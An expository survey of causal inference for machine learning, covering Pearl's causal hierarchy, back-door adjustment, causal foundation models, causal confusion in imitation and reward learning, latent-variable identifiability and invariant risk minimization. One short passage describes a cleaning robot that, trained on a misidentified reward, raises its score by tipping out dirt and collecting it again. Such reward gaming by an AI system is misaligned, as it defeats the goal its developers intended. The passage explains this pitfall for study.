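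Convergent validity is the weakest of the three criteria, because benchmarks with a shared flaw would agree with one another. Waterbirds also had an advantage because one of the other benchmarks, Citybirds, had the same K. Bell and colleagues had made Citybirds by putting city and country scenes behind the birds. They advise developers to estimate K for their own data and choose a method that does well on benchmarks with a similar value. This requires group labels, so it cannot help with a spurious feature that nobody has noticed.

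### What one score can support

Accuracy on matched data estimates accuracy on new cases from the same distribution. It can also predict accuracy after a particular shift if researchers have already tested many similar models on that shift and found that their matched and shifted accuracies fall along a line. Camelyon17 shows no such line, so a matched accuracy of 95 per cent there is almost useless for predicting accuracy at a new hospital.

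Accuracy on shifted data is evidence only about the particular shift tested. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray network did slightly worse at Stanford than on matched data but better in Hanoi, so a test at either hospital would have given the wrong impression of how it performed at the other. To show that a model does not rely on a particular spurious feature, developers must test it on data where that feature does not correlate with the label, and check accuracy separately on the cases where the two conflict. Even a perfect result would not rule out reliance on another feature that still correlates with the label in the test data.

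## Can observational data show what would happen if someone acted?

Consider two machines, each with two lights, X and Y, that are either on (1) or off (0). In the first machine, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X 90 per cent of the time. In the second, a hidden fair coin U sets X, and Y copies U 90 per cent of the time. Someone who watches the lights sees the same combinations in the same proportions on both machines:

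| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 45% | 5% |
| X off | 5% | 45% |

P(Y=1 | X=1) is therefore 0.9 for both machines, and the rule "Y matches X" predicts equally well on both. The machines differ when someone switches X on by hand. In the first, Y still copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In the second, switching X on doesn't affect the hidden coin, so Y comes on half the time and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5.

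No amount of observation can tell the machines apart, because the probability of any sequence of observations is a product of entries from the table, and the table is the same for both. But in a small experiment where someone switched X on 20 times, Y would come on about 18 times in the first machine and about 10 times in the second.

The observations do set some limits. X is already on in half the trials, and switching it on changes nothing there, so Y must be on in at least 45 per cent of all trials. In the other half, where X would have been off, Y could be on in anywhere from none to all of the trials. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) can therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. The width of this range equals the share of trials in which X would have been off, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

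### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that the problem with the two machines is general. They describe a system by a structural causal model (SCM), which consists of hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables. Both machines are SCMs. An intervention do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

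The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three layers of questions that people can answer with any structural causal model (SCM). The first layer concerns what people observe, the second what would happen if someone intervened, and the third what would have happened in particular cases if something had been different.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the layers with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. High blood pressure occurs in 95 per cent of resistant patients and in nobody else. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the rest.

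| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seeing | What share of the treated patients survive? | 74% |
| 2. Doing | What share would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25% |
| 3. Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

If everybody took the drug, 25 per cent of patients would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The records still make the drug look very effective, because only 32 per cent of untreated patients survive. Doctors get good results with it because they mostly give it to the patients it helps. An official who read the records as evidence for treating everyone would cause many deaths.

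### The causal hierarchy theorem

For a given SCM, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every SCM that matches it on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, observational data would determine the effect of every intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all SCMs, no such collapse occurs.

Here, "almost all" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Bareinboim and colleagues group together SCMs that agree on all three layers and represent each group as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The points where any layer collapses have zero volume in that space, just as a line on a square has zero area. One exception is an SCM in which X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X. In that case, observations and experiments together determine every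 answer on layer 3.

Observational data alone never determine the effects of every possible intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every SCM, another SCM produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the observed variables affect one another, the other SCM can be like the second machine, in which one hidden variable generates all the observed variables and none of them affects any other.

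Two variables can be independent in observational data even if changing one would affect the other. Suppose that half of all patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. The treatment may do nothing, but Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system that produces the same data even though the treatment would help some patients. In this system, each patient has two hidden coin flips and receives the treatment only when the coins match. Patients recover if the first coin is heads. Treatment would also cure those whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but under existing practice they never receive it because their coins do not match. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

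Randomised trials have a similar limit. If half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment may have done nothing, or it may have saved the half who would otherwise have died and killed the half who would otherwise have lived. The trial gives the right average effect in both cases, but it cannot show whether a particular patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it.

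"Zero volume" depends on how volume is measured, and some statisticians distrust such arguments. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, therefore prove a topological version. The cases in which experiments determine every answer on layer 3 form a "meager" set, meaning it is topologically negligible. This set contains no open set, and open sets correspond to the hypotheses that data can verify, so even infinitely many ideal experiments could not confirm that a system is one of the exceptions. Any assumption strong enough to license such inferences in general is therefore statistically unverifiable, even if the order of the variables in time is known. The meager set concerns only the step from doing to imagining. For the step from seeing to doing, Ibeling and Icard confirm that there are no exceptions.

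The theorem is about inference without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field studies the assumptions under which observational data do determine an effect. The theorem also does not imply that P(Y | X) always differs from P(Y | do(X)). The two are equal in the first machine, but an observer cannot establish this by watching the lights.

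Some assumptions can make up for having no experiments. Ibeling and Icard note that observational data determine the whole causal model when all effects are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Because the noise is not Gaussian, a line fitted in the wrong direction leaves errors that depend on the input, which shows which way the effect runs. This doesn't help with the two machines, where the question is whether there is a hidden common cause.

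### What a causal graph adds

In the drug example, a researcher who knows the causal graph and has records of blood pressure can recover the true effect without an experiment. Let X be the drug, Y survival and Z high blood pressure. Resistance, which is latent, affects both Z and Y, and doctors choose X based only on Z. The unwanted correlation between X and Y runs along the path X ← Z ← resistance → Y. Pearl called this a back-door path because it has an arrow pointing into X. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure blocks the path.

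The back-door adjustment follows in three steps. The first splits the patients by Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

The drug does not affect Z, because Z comes before the doctor's decision, so P(z | do(x)) is simply P(z). And among patients with the same Z, the choice of treatment is unrelated to anything else that affects survival. Those who happened to receive x therefore show what would happen to everyone in the group, so P(y | do(x), z) is P(y | x, z). The result is

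P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Ordinary conditioning would weight each group by P(z | x) instead, as in the ice-cream example.

In the drug example, 23.75 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. With the drug, all of these patients survive, but only 1.64 per cent of the others do, so the adjustment gives an overall survival rate of 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. Without the drug, the two groups' survival rates are 70 and 30.66 per cent respectively, which gives 0.40. The researcher has calculated the correct layer 2 answers from records of treatment, blood pressure and survival. Resistance can stay latent because the doctors responded to it only through blood pressure, which they recorded.

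*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), an introduction to using pretrained networks for causal questions, lists the assumptions behind the formula. *Ignorability* means that the recorded variables account for every reason, other than the treatment's effect, why treatment and outcome might be related. *Positivity* means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. There must also be no interference between patients, as there would be if vaccinating one protected another, and no hidden versions of the treatment with different effects.

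Ignorability is the main weakness, because no test on the data can confirm it. If doctors also noticed how robust a patient looked and didn't write it down, the same calculation would give a wrong answer, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. Positivity can fail too. In the second machine, X always equals U, so even if the hidden coin were recorded, there would be no cases with X on and U off, and adjustment could not recover the effect of X. Similarly, if every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, no one can tell from the photographs whether build or background matters.

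A graph can still help when no set of recorded variables blocks every back-door path. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), yields a formula for every effect that the graph makes identifiable. Some data contain an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with either. An instrument often narrows the effect to a range of values but doesn't determine it exactly.

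### Neural networks with a graph built in

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that even a neural network large enough to approximate any function cannot necessarily learn the causal model from observational data. They define a neural causal model as an SCM in which a separate neural network computes each observed variable from its causes and random noise. For any SCM with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it on all three layers. But many others match it only on the first, and training on observational data does not favour the right one. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore applies to neural causal models too.

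Xia and colleagues solve this by building the causal graph into the model. Each network receives only the variables the graph lists as direct causes, and two networks share a source of noise only if the graph allows a hidden common cause. Their algorithm then decides whether the graph and the observational distribution together determine the effect, and estimates it if they do.

For the two machines, the answer depends on the graph. If the graph contains X → Y and no hidden common cause, every neural causal model that fits the observations gives 0.9 for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). If it also allows a hidden common cause, models that fit equally well can give any answer from 0.45 to 0.95. A larger network would not fit the table any better or change this range.

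### Causal foundation models

Drawing a graph and choosing an estimator for every new problem takes expertise. Since 2025, researchers have been training causal foundation models. These networks take in a whole table of observational data and estimate a treatment's effect, without changing their weights for each new table.

Stith and colleagues describe training the network on simulated data, because real observational data never include the true effect. A program first draws an SCM at random and uses it to generate an observational dataset. It then intervenes in the same SCM to find the true effect. The network receives only the observational dataset, and training raises the probability it gives to the true effect. After many repetitions with different SCMs, the network has learned to turn an observational dataset into a distribution over possible effects.

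The assumptions that an analyst would have stated in a graph are now in the simulator. The three models that Stith and colleagues compare handle this differently:

| Model | SCMs in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Do-PFN (2025) | Includes some that observational data cannot tell apart |
| CausalPFN (2025) | Only SCMs in which the back-door assumptions hold |
| CausalFM (2026) | Separate versions for back-door problems, instruments and a third setting |

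Suppose a simulator produces the two machines equally often. However many observations the network receives, each machine remains equally likely, so an ideal network would divide its probability equally between 0.9 and 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.7, which is wrong for both machines, but its uncertainty would correctly reflect that the data cannot distinguish them. If the simulator produced only machines like the first, the network would confidently answer 0.9 even for the second machine, where the true value is 0.5. The CausalPFN paper proves that, as the dataset grows, the model's average estimate converges to the true value if and only if the observational data identify that value among the SCMs in the simulator.

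These models can still be very useful. Stith and colleagues report that they match or outperform leading estimators tuned separately for each dataset. But the benchmark they use, based on employment data, generates outcomes from the recorded variables alone. This guarantees ignorability, so a high score doesn't show how well the models would perform on data with a hidden confounder.

The same limit applies to *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues tested whether better prediction leads to better estimates of effects. They used TabPFN, a foundation model for predicting missing entries in tables, inside standard estimators that rely on predictions of who gets treated and how each person would fare. In simulations with complicated confounding and 5,000 cases, the estimates based on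 TabPFN had a bias of less than 2 per cent of the true effect, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for three combinations of conventional methods. Averaged over all sample sizes, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect about 90 per cent of the time with TabPFN and 66 per cent with the best conventional alternative.

TabPFN did worse on small samples. Even in a simple problem, its coverage fell to 66 per cent with 200 cases when the same cases were used both to make the predictions and to estimate the effect. Still, the results suggest that a better predictor can substantially improve the estimate of an effect that is already identifiable. Weckstein and colleagues designed all their simulations to satisfy ignorability, so the results are not evidence that a better predictor can identify an effect that is otherwise unidentifiable.

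*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that TabPFN's internal representations contain information about which variables cause which. The researchers trained a second network to predict causal graphs from these representations. This network outperformed several traditional methods, although its precision fell as the number of variables grew. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the test datasets combined 300 observations with 300 results of interventions, and the simulator that produced the second network's training data included no hidden common causes.

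### Certifying that the remaining models agree

An experimenter doesn't need to identify the true causal model to decide on an intervention if every model that still fits the evidence predicts the same result for it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure.

They first prove that observation alone cannot provide such a certificate. As in Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility proof, two models can fit the same data but disagree, so no single answer can be right for both. If the models disagree on 40 per cent of the interventions under consideration, any set of predictions is wrong on at least 20 per cent of all those interventions under one of the two models.

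Their procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations and sets a limit on the cost of an intervention. It looks for an intervention within that limit for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates predict the same result for every intervention within the limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, these predictions are all correct, including those for interventions that nobody carried out.

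Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the label depends on whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers recoloured or replaced a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct, shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, because the networks had learned to rely on colour. Giving one in ten training digits a random colour reduced this error rate to 3 per cent.

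The researchers then audited 18 specially built networks to find how each used shape and colour. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. They checked the certificates against every permitted edit and found that every certificate was correct in the 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates.

The guarantee fails if none of the candidate models is right. In three of the networks, an internal unit that every candidate treated as important had no effect on the output. When interventions could include setting that unit directly, up to the highest cost limit, 97 per cent of runs ended with an invalid certificate. The procedure missed the error because it tests only points on which the candidates differ, and they all contained the same error. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of the invalid certificates. The certificate therefore requires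 only that one of a large set of models is right, which is a weaker assumption than that one particular graph is right. Random checks can sometimes show that even the weaker assumption is false.

### When a predictor chooses the actions

In the cases so far, someone asks a model about an intervention. A model that controls a robot or a car intervenes every time it acts, even if it was trained only to predict.

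In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers record an expert's observations and actions, train a model to predict the action from the observation, and then let the model act on its predictions. Suppose a car's recorder stores the view of the road and the position of the brake pedal ten times a second, and the driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds on average. The rule "do what the driver did a moment ago" is then right 98 per cent of the time. If a rule based on the view of the road is right 95 per cent of the time, ERM selects the rule that copies the previous action. But a car that follows this rule and sets off with the brake released will never brake, because the previous action now comes from the rule and no longer depends on what a driver saw.

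de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this as a causal problem. The model has to find out which observations caused the expert's actions, and a good prediction of those actions does not establish that. They point out an odd consequence, which is that giving the model more information can make it perform worse. In the example, deleting the brake pedal from the records would force the model to watch the road. De Haan and colleagues found causal confusion in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

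Their remedy is to intervene, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes as a two-stage process. The developers first train policies for many possible causal graphs, each with a different set of observations as the causes of the expert's actions. They then find the right graph by letting the policies act in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods provide information that the recordings lack. For example, a policy that ignores the road may predict the recorded actions well, but letting it drive reveals the error because it crashes.

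Later work has confirmed the problem and tried other solutions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls copying previous actions the most common form of causal confusion in imitation learning. Its method trains a second network to detect traces of the unwanted signal, and trains the policy so that this network fails to detect them. This avoids searching through causal graphs, but someone has to know beforehand which signal is misleading.

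*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) added nuisance variables to simulated control tasks, and all the standard imitation methods it tested failed. These included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which performs excellently on the ordinary versions of almost all the tasks with very few demonstrations. A method that planned ahead at each decision was much more robust in every environment, though the nuisance variables still affected it.

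Irrelevant objects can also cause confusion. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) placed six distracting cubes with fixed colours and positions in the training scenes for a simulated two-armed robot, then changed the surroundings but not the task. Its causal method, Causal-ACT, succeeded 82 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the test condition. The demonstrations came from a script with access to complete information about the scene, so the researchers knew that the cubes did not influence the actions. It can be harder to know what human demonstrators were responding to.

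Causal confusion can also affect the goal that a system pursues. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of clips of a robot's behaviour, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips they prefer. A second stage of training then makes the robot seek high scores. Suppose a reward model for a cleaning robot computes

r = a × (cleanliness of the floor) + b × (dirt collected)

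and gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the preferred clip always has one more unit of both cleanliness and dirt collected, this probability depends only on a + b. The values a = 2, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 2 both give 88 per cent, so the comparisons cannot distinguish them, however many people make. A robot trained with the second reward could raise its score by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again.

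*Causal Machine Learning* summarises a systematic study of this problem by Tien and colleagues, who found causal confusion in three robot learning tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. They also varied the type of training data, the capacity of the reward model and how the preferences were generated. The reward model needed fewer examples when demonstrators were trying to teach, but every method of collecting preferences was still prone to causal confusion.

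In the cleaning example, a single comparison between a clip of a clean floor and a clip of a robot repeatedly collecting the same dirt would distinguish the two rewards. The original clips probably don't include this behaviour, because a robot is unlikely to learn it until it is trained on the wrong reward. Developers can look for it by training a robot on the current reward model, asking people to compare the new clips, and updating the reward model before relying on it.

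## Can a model recover the hidden variables from the data?

The shop in the ice-cream example never recorded the weather, but the weather affected what it did record. If a model could work out the weather from those effects, it could use the rule that holds in both towns. Whether a model can do this depends on how many effects the data contain and what a developer can assume about them.

### Counting the signs of a hidden class

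Suppose a latent variable has two values, such as sun and no sun, and the data contain k yes-or-no signs of it that are independent of one another given its value. The model has 1 + 2k unknowns: the share of people in the sun and, for each sign, its probability in the sun and out of it. The data supply 2^k − 1 quantities, because the shares of the 2^k combinations of signs must add up to 1.

The shop has two signs, shorts and ice cream, which gives 5 unknowns but only 3 quantities to determine them, so many different sets of habits fit its records equally well. The table compares the true habits in the sunny town with an invented alternative. In both, two-thirds of the people are in the sun.

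| | True habits (%) | Alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wear shorts in the sun / otherwise | 60 / 30 | 63 / 24 |
| Buy ice cream in the sun / otherwise | 90 / 25 | 85 / 35 |
| Sunny town: wear shorts | 50 | 50 |
| Sunny town: buy ice cream | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Sunny town: do both | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Cloudy town: people in shorts who will buy | 38 | 58 |

The last row is a forecast for the cloudy town, where a third of people wear shorts, and it assumes that only the weather differs between the towns. A developer who chose the alternative would wrongly predict a purchase there, and the sunny town's records would contain no evidence against the alternative.

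A third sign, such as sunglasses, gives 7 unknowns and 7 quantities. Write c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ for the covariances between pairs of signs, t for the average product of all three signs' deviations from their means, and π for the share of people in the sun. Then

t² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)]

The shop can calculate the left-hand side from its records. If half the people in the sun wear sunglasses and a tenth of the others do, the left-hand side is 0.5, so π is either 2/3 or 1/3. These are the same solution with the labels "sun" and "no sun" swapped. Once the shop has chosen the labels, it can calculate the other six unknowns.

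The calculation fails if one of the signs does not depend on the weather, because two of the covariances are then zero. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call such a model generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameter values. They prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no signs are enough for r hidden classes, where the brackets mean rounding up, so three signs are enough for two classes and nine for sixteen.

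Having at least as many observable quantities as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four signs, which has 14 unknowns and 15 observable quantities. The distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same distribution.

These results assume that the number of classes is known. Mazaheri (2024) points out in *Combining Sources and Leveraging Contexts* that a latent variable with 2^n values can produce any distribution of n yes-or-no signs, since it can have one value for each combination. He defends assuming a small number of classes partly by arguing that common ancestry, geography and time tend to sort people into groups. The results also assume the independence of the signs. With three signs, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven quantities, which leaves almost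 nothing to test that assumption with.

### Rotating the hidden variables

More signs helped the shop, but in other models no number of measurements is enough. Suppose pupils have two independent abilities, verbal (v) and mathematical (m), each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their test scores, relative to the average, are

history = 2v + m

physics = v + 2m

Now define general ability as g = (v + m)/√2 and a leaning towards words as w = (v − m)/√2. These are also independent standard Gaussian variables, and the same scores are

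history = (3g + w)/√2

physics = (3g − w)/√2

Under both descriptions, each score has a variance of 5 and the covariance is 4. Since means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, the school cannot tell, however many pupils it tests, whether it has measured verbal and mathematical ability or general ability and a leaning. Adding more tests would not help either, because anyone could rewrite them in terms of g and w.

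Going from v and m to g and w rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The density of two independent standard Gaussian variables is proportional to exp[−(v² + m²)/2], which depends only on the distance from the origin and so is the same in every direction. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this symmetry as an old problem in factor analysis, the standard statistical method for finding such hidden variables.

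The problem disappears if the abilities are not Gaussian. Suppose each ability is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then exactly one of g and w is zero, so they are no longer independent. Only the original axes give independent variables. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals, and recovers the hidden variables up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof that ICA can do this to the 1950s.

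### Nonlinear mixtures

ICA assumes that the observations are weighted sums of the hidden variables, but the pixels of a photograph depend on the animal, the light and the camera angle in far more complicated ways. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; full paper 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form.

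Their argument works for any two measurements, such as the physics and history scores. For each pupil, take the physics score and the pupil's percentile in history among pupils with the same physics score. The percentile is evenly spread from 0 to 100 whatever the physics score is, so the two numbers are independent, and together they determine both original scores. A method that looks only for independent variables could therefore return the physics score as a "hidden variable", even though it is a mixture of two abilities. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd. Non-Gaussian distributions don't help, because a nonlinear function can transform any continuous variable to have any other distribution.

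*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to methods for learning disentangled representations, in which each number corresponds to one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. These methods are unsupervised, meaning that they see only the images, without labels for the factors. The paper proves that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many transformations mix every variable with every other but leave their joint distribution unchanged. A model built on the mixed variables can produce exactly the same images as the original model, so a method that recovers the latent variables of one model must fail to recover those of the other.

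They then tested what happens in practice by training more than 12,000 networks. They used six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six settings and 50 random seeds for each method. Each network compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed the image from them, with a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed.

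Some of the networks scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to pick them out without knowing the true factors. When they took the method and setting that scored best on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59.3 per cent of the time. When they also changed the measure of disentanglement, this fell to 54.9 per cent. The scores are also imperfect, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, found that different measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

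The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether large networks infer hidden causes. It does show that any success depends on a bias that happens to match the data.

### Information that makes recovery possible

Data from a second school could settle the question about the pupils' abilities. Suppose verbal ability varies twice as much there, so that v has a variance of 4 while m still has a variance of 1. If v and m are independent in both schools, then g and w have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Of all the rotated pairs, only v and m are independent in both schools, which rules out the other rotations. This works only if the tests measure the abilities in the same way at both schools. The second school would not help if both abilities varied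 twice as much there, because the distribution would still be the same in every direction.

The school's name is an auxiliary variable here, an extra observed variable that the distribution of the latent variables depends on. A class label or the time of a recording can also be an auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that auxiliary variables can make even nonlinear mixtures identifiable, provided that the latent variables are independent once the auxiliary variable is known and that their distributions change enough with it.

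The order of observations can also help, because consecutive days can take the place of separate signs. Suppose the shop records only whether it sells out of ice cream each day, and the chance of sun depends only on whether the previous day was sunny. This one sign would not be enough if the days were unrelated. However, a theorem by Allman and colleagues implies that the joint distribution of sales on three consecutive days generically determines how often the weather changes and how it affects sales, again up to swapping the labels.

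Interventions provide still more information. Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover both the latent variables and the causal links between them from raw data such as images. Many of their methods require data from several environments, each with an intervention on a latent variable.

"Recover" has a limited meaning in these results. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that, in the best case, each learned number is an invertible function of one true variable, and the order of the variables is arbitrary. For example, a model might represent an object's size by its logarithm. In weaker results, the model recovers only blocks of variables, so it can separate the animal from the background but not the animal's size from its colour.

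### Correlated factors

Most disentanglement methods assume that the factors are independent, as they are in the usual test datasets. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the factors are correlated. Their opening example is body height and foot length, which are correlated because both depend on age and sex.

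A model that treats height and foot length as two independent variables will generate many short people with very long feet. Since such people are rare in the data, the model fits badly. It can fit better by using one variable for overall size and another for how far a person's foot length is from the average for their height. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the model's latent variables are independent, the model can match the data perfectly only if its variables mix the factors. When the factors are independent, separate and mixed variables can fit the data equally well, but when the factors are correlated, the mixed variables fit better.

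The researchers trained 4,260 networks, some on images in which they had correlated two factors. They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the network's representation. In one dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, object size and viewing angle scored 0.38 when their correlation was strongest, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without the correlation, the pair scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

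A little extra information largely fixed the problem. A simple correction using the true size and angle of just 100 images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even without labels showing which factor had changed. The pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data, so the benefit came from knowing that the other factors had stayed the same. Neighbouring frames of a video might provide similar pairs.

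### Causal representation learning on real data

An identifiability proof describes what unlimited data would determine if every assumption held. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical system they controlled, a tunnel containing a light source, two rotating polarising filters, sensors and a camera. The five hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers knew the true values, and an ordinary network trained with those values could recover them from the images.

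None of the three methods recovered all the variables it was supposed to:

- The first method used 60,000 images, including some from interventions on each variable. On images from a simulator, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true variables. On real images this fell to 0.29, and five training runs produced very different causal graphs.
- The second compared different views of the same scene. It found the colours, but it could not extract a filter's angle from the images even when the other view was a nearly perfect measurement of that angle.
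- The third used sequences in which it knew which variable had undergone an intervention at each step. It failed on real and simulated data alike.

The first method's failure probably comes from noise in the camera and the light source, since the method assumes that the same hidden values always produce the same image. The other two failures are harder to explain. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out unsuitable network designs or too little data, so the variables may still have been identifiable. The results nonetheless show that a proof of identifiability is a poor guide to whether a method will work. The test was also easier than most real problems, because the researchers could choose the hidden variables' distribution to suit each method.

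Theorists have continued to look for weaker assumptions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives conditions for models in which the latent variables take a limited number of values. One condition is that every latent variable has at least two observed signs that depend on it alone, which is easier to satisfy when the data contain many signs. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) also focuses on identifiability and does not analyse how much data an algorithm would need. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) addresses learning from few environments and finite samples.

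### What a recovered variable causes

Suppose the shop has used shorts, ice cream and sunglasses to recover the hidden variable Z, including its distribution and its relation to each sign. The results fit the true graph, X ← Z → Y, in which Z affects both shorts and ice cream purchases. They fit equally well with X → Z → Y, in which shorts affect Z and Z affects ice cream purchases. Both graphs make the signs independent once Z is known and can produce exactly the same data.

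If someone put the whole sunny town in shorts, the share of buyers would stay at 68 per cent under the first graph. Under the second, it would rise to 77 per cent, the share among people who now wear shorts. People can reject the second graph because they know that clothes do not change the weather, but the data show only that Z has two values, not that it is the weather. The causal hierarchy theorem describes this gap between observing and intervening, which remains even when a model recovers Z.

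A recovered variable can still help to estimate an effect if the causal graph comes from another source. Mazaheri gives a method that takes the graph of the observed variables as given and recovers a hidden class, even when those variables affect one another. A researcher can then adjust for the class as if it had been recorded.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, make a similar assumption to separate a label's causes from spurious features. In one of their examples, the people who photograph cats and dogs go out at different times and in different weather, so the animal in a photo is correlated with grass or snow in the scene. The model has one group of latent variables for the animal and another for the scene. Sun and colleagues prove that if the correlation between the groups varies enough across environments, the data determine which information belongs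 to the animal and which to the scene. For the proof, they assume that both groups affect the image but only the animal group affects the label.

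## Does training on several environments help?

Sun and colleagues' proof requires several environments in which the link between the animal and the scene varies in strength. Other methods use this variation to search for a prediction rule that is right in every training environment, without recovering any latent variables. The aim is for the rule to be right in new environments too. ERM cannot use this variation because it pools the examples without tracking which environment each one came from.

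### A cause, an effect and two environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the target Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, and σ² differs between environments. X₁ predicts Y with an error variance of σ², and X₂ measures Y with an error variance of 1. The best rule that uses both weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance:

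prediction = [1/(σ² + 1)] X₁ + [σ²/(σ² + 1)] X₂

The table gives the regression weights in two training environments.

| Features in the regression | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. ERM on the pooled data relies almost entirely on X₂, with weights of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the regression on X₁ alone.

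The pooled rule goes wrong if something interferes with X₂. If a faulty sensor always reported X₂ as 100, the pooled rule's predictions would be about 94 too high on average, while the rule based on X₁ would be as accurate as before. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any such intervention on X₂, so the rule based on X₁ alone is the only one with a limited worst-case error.

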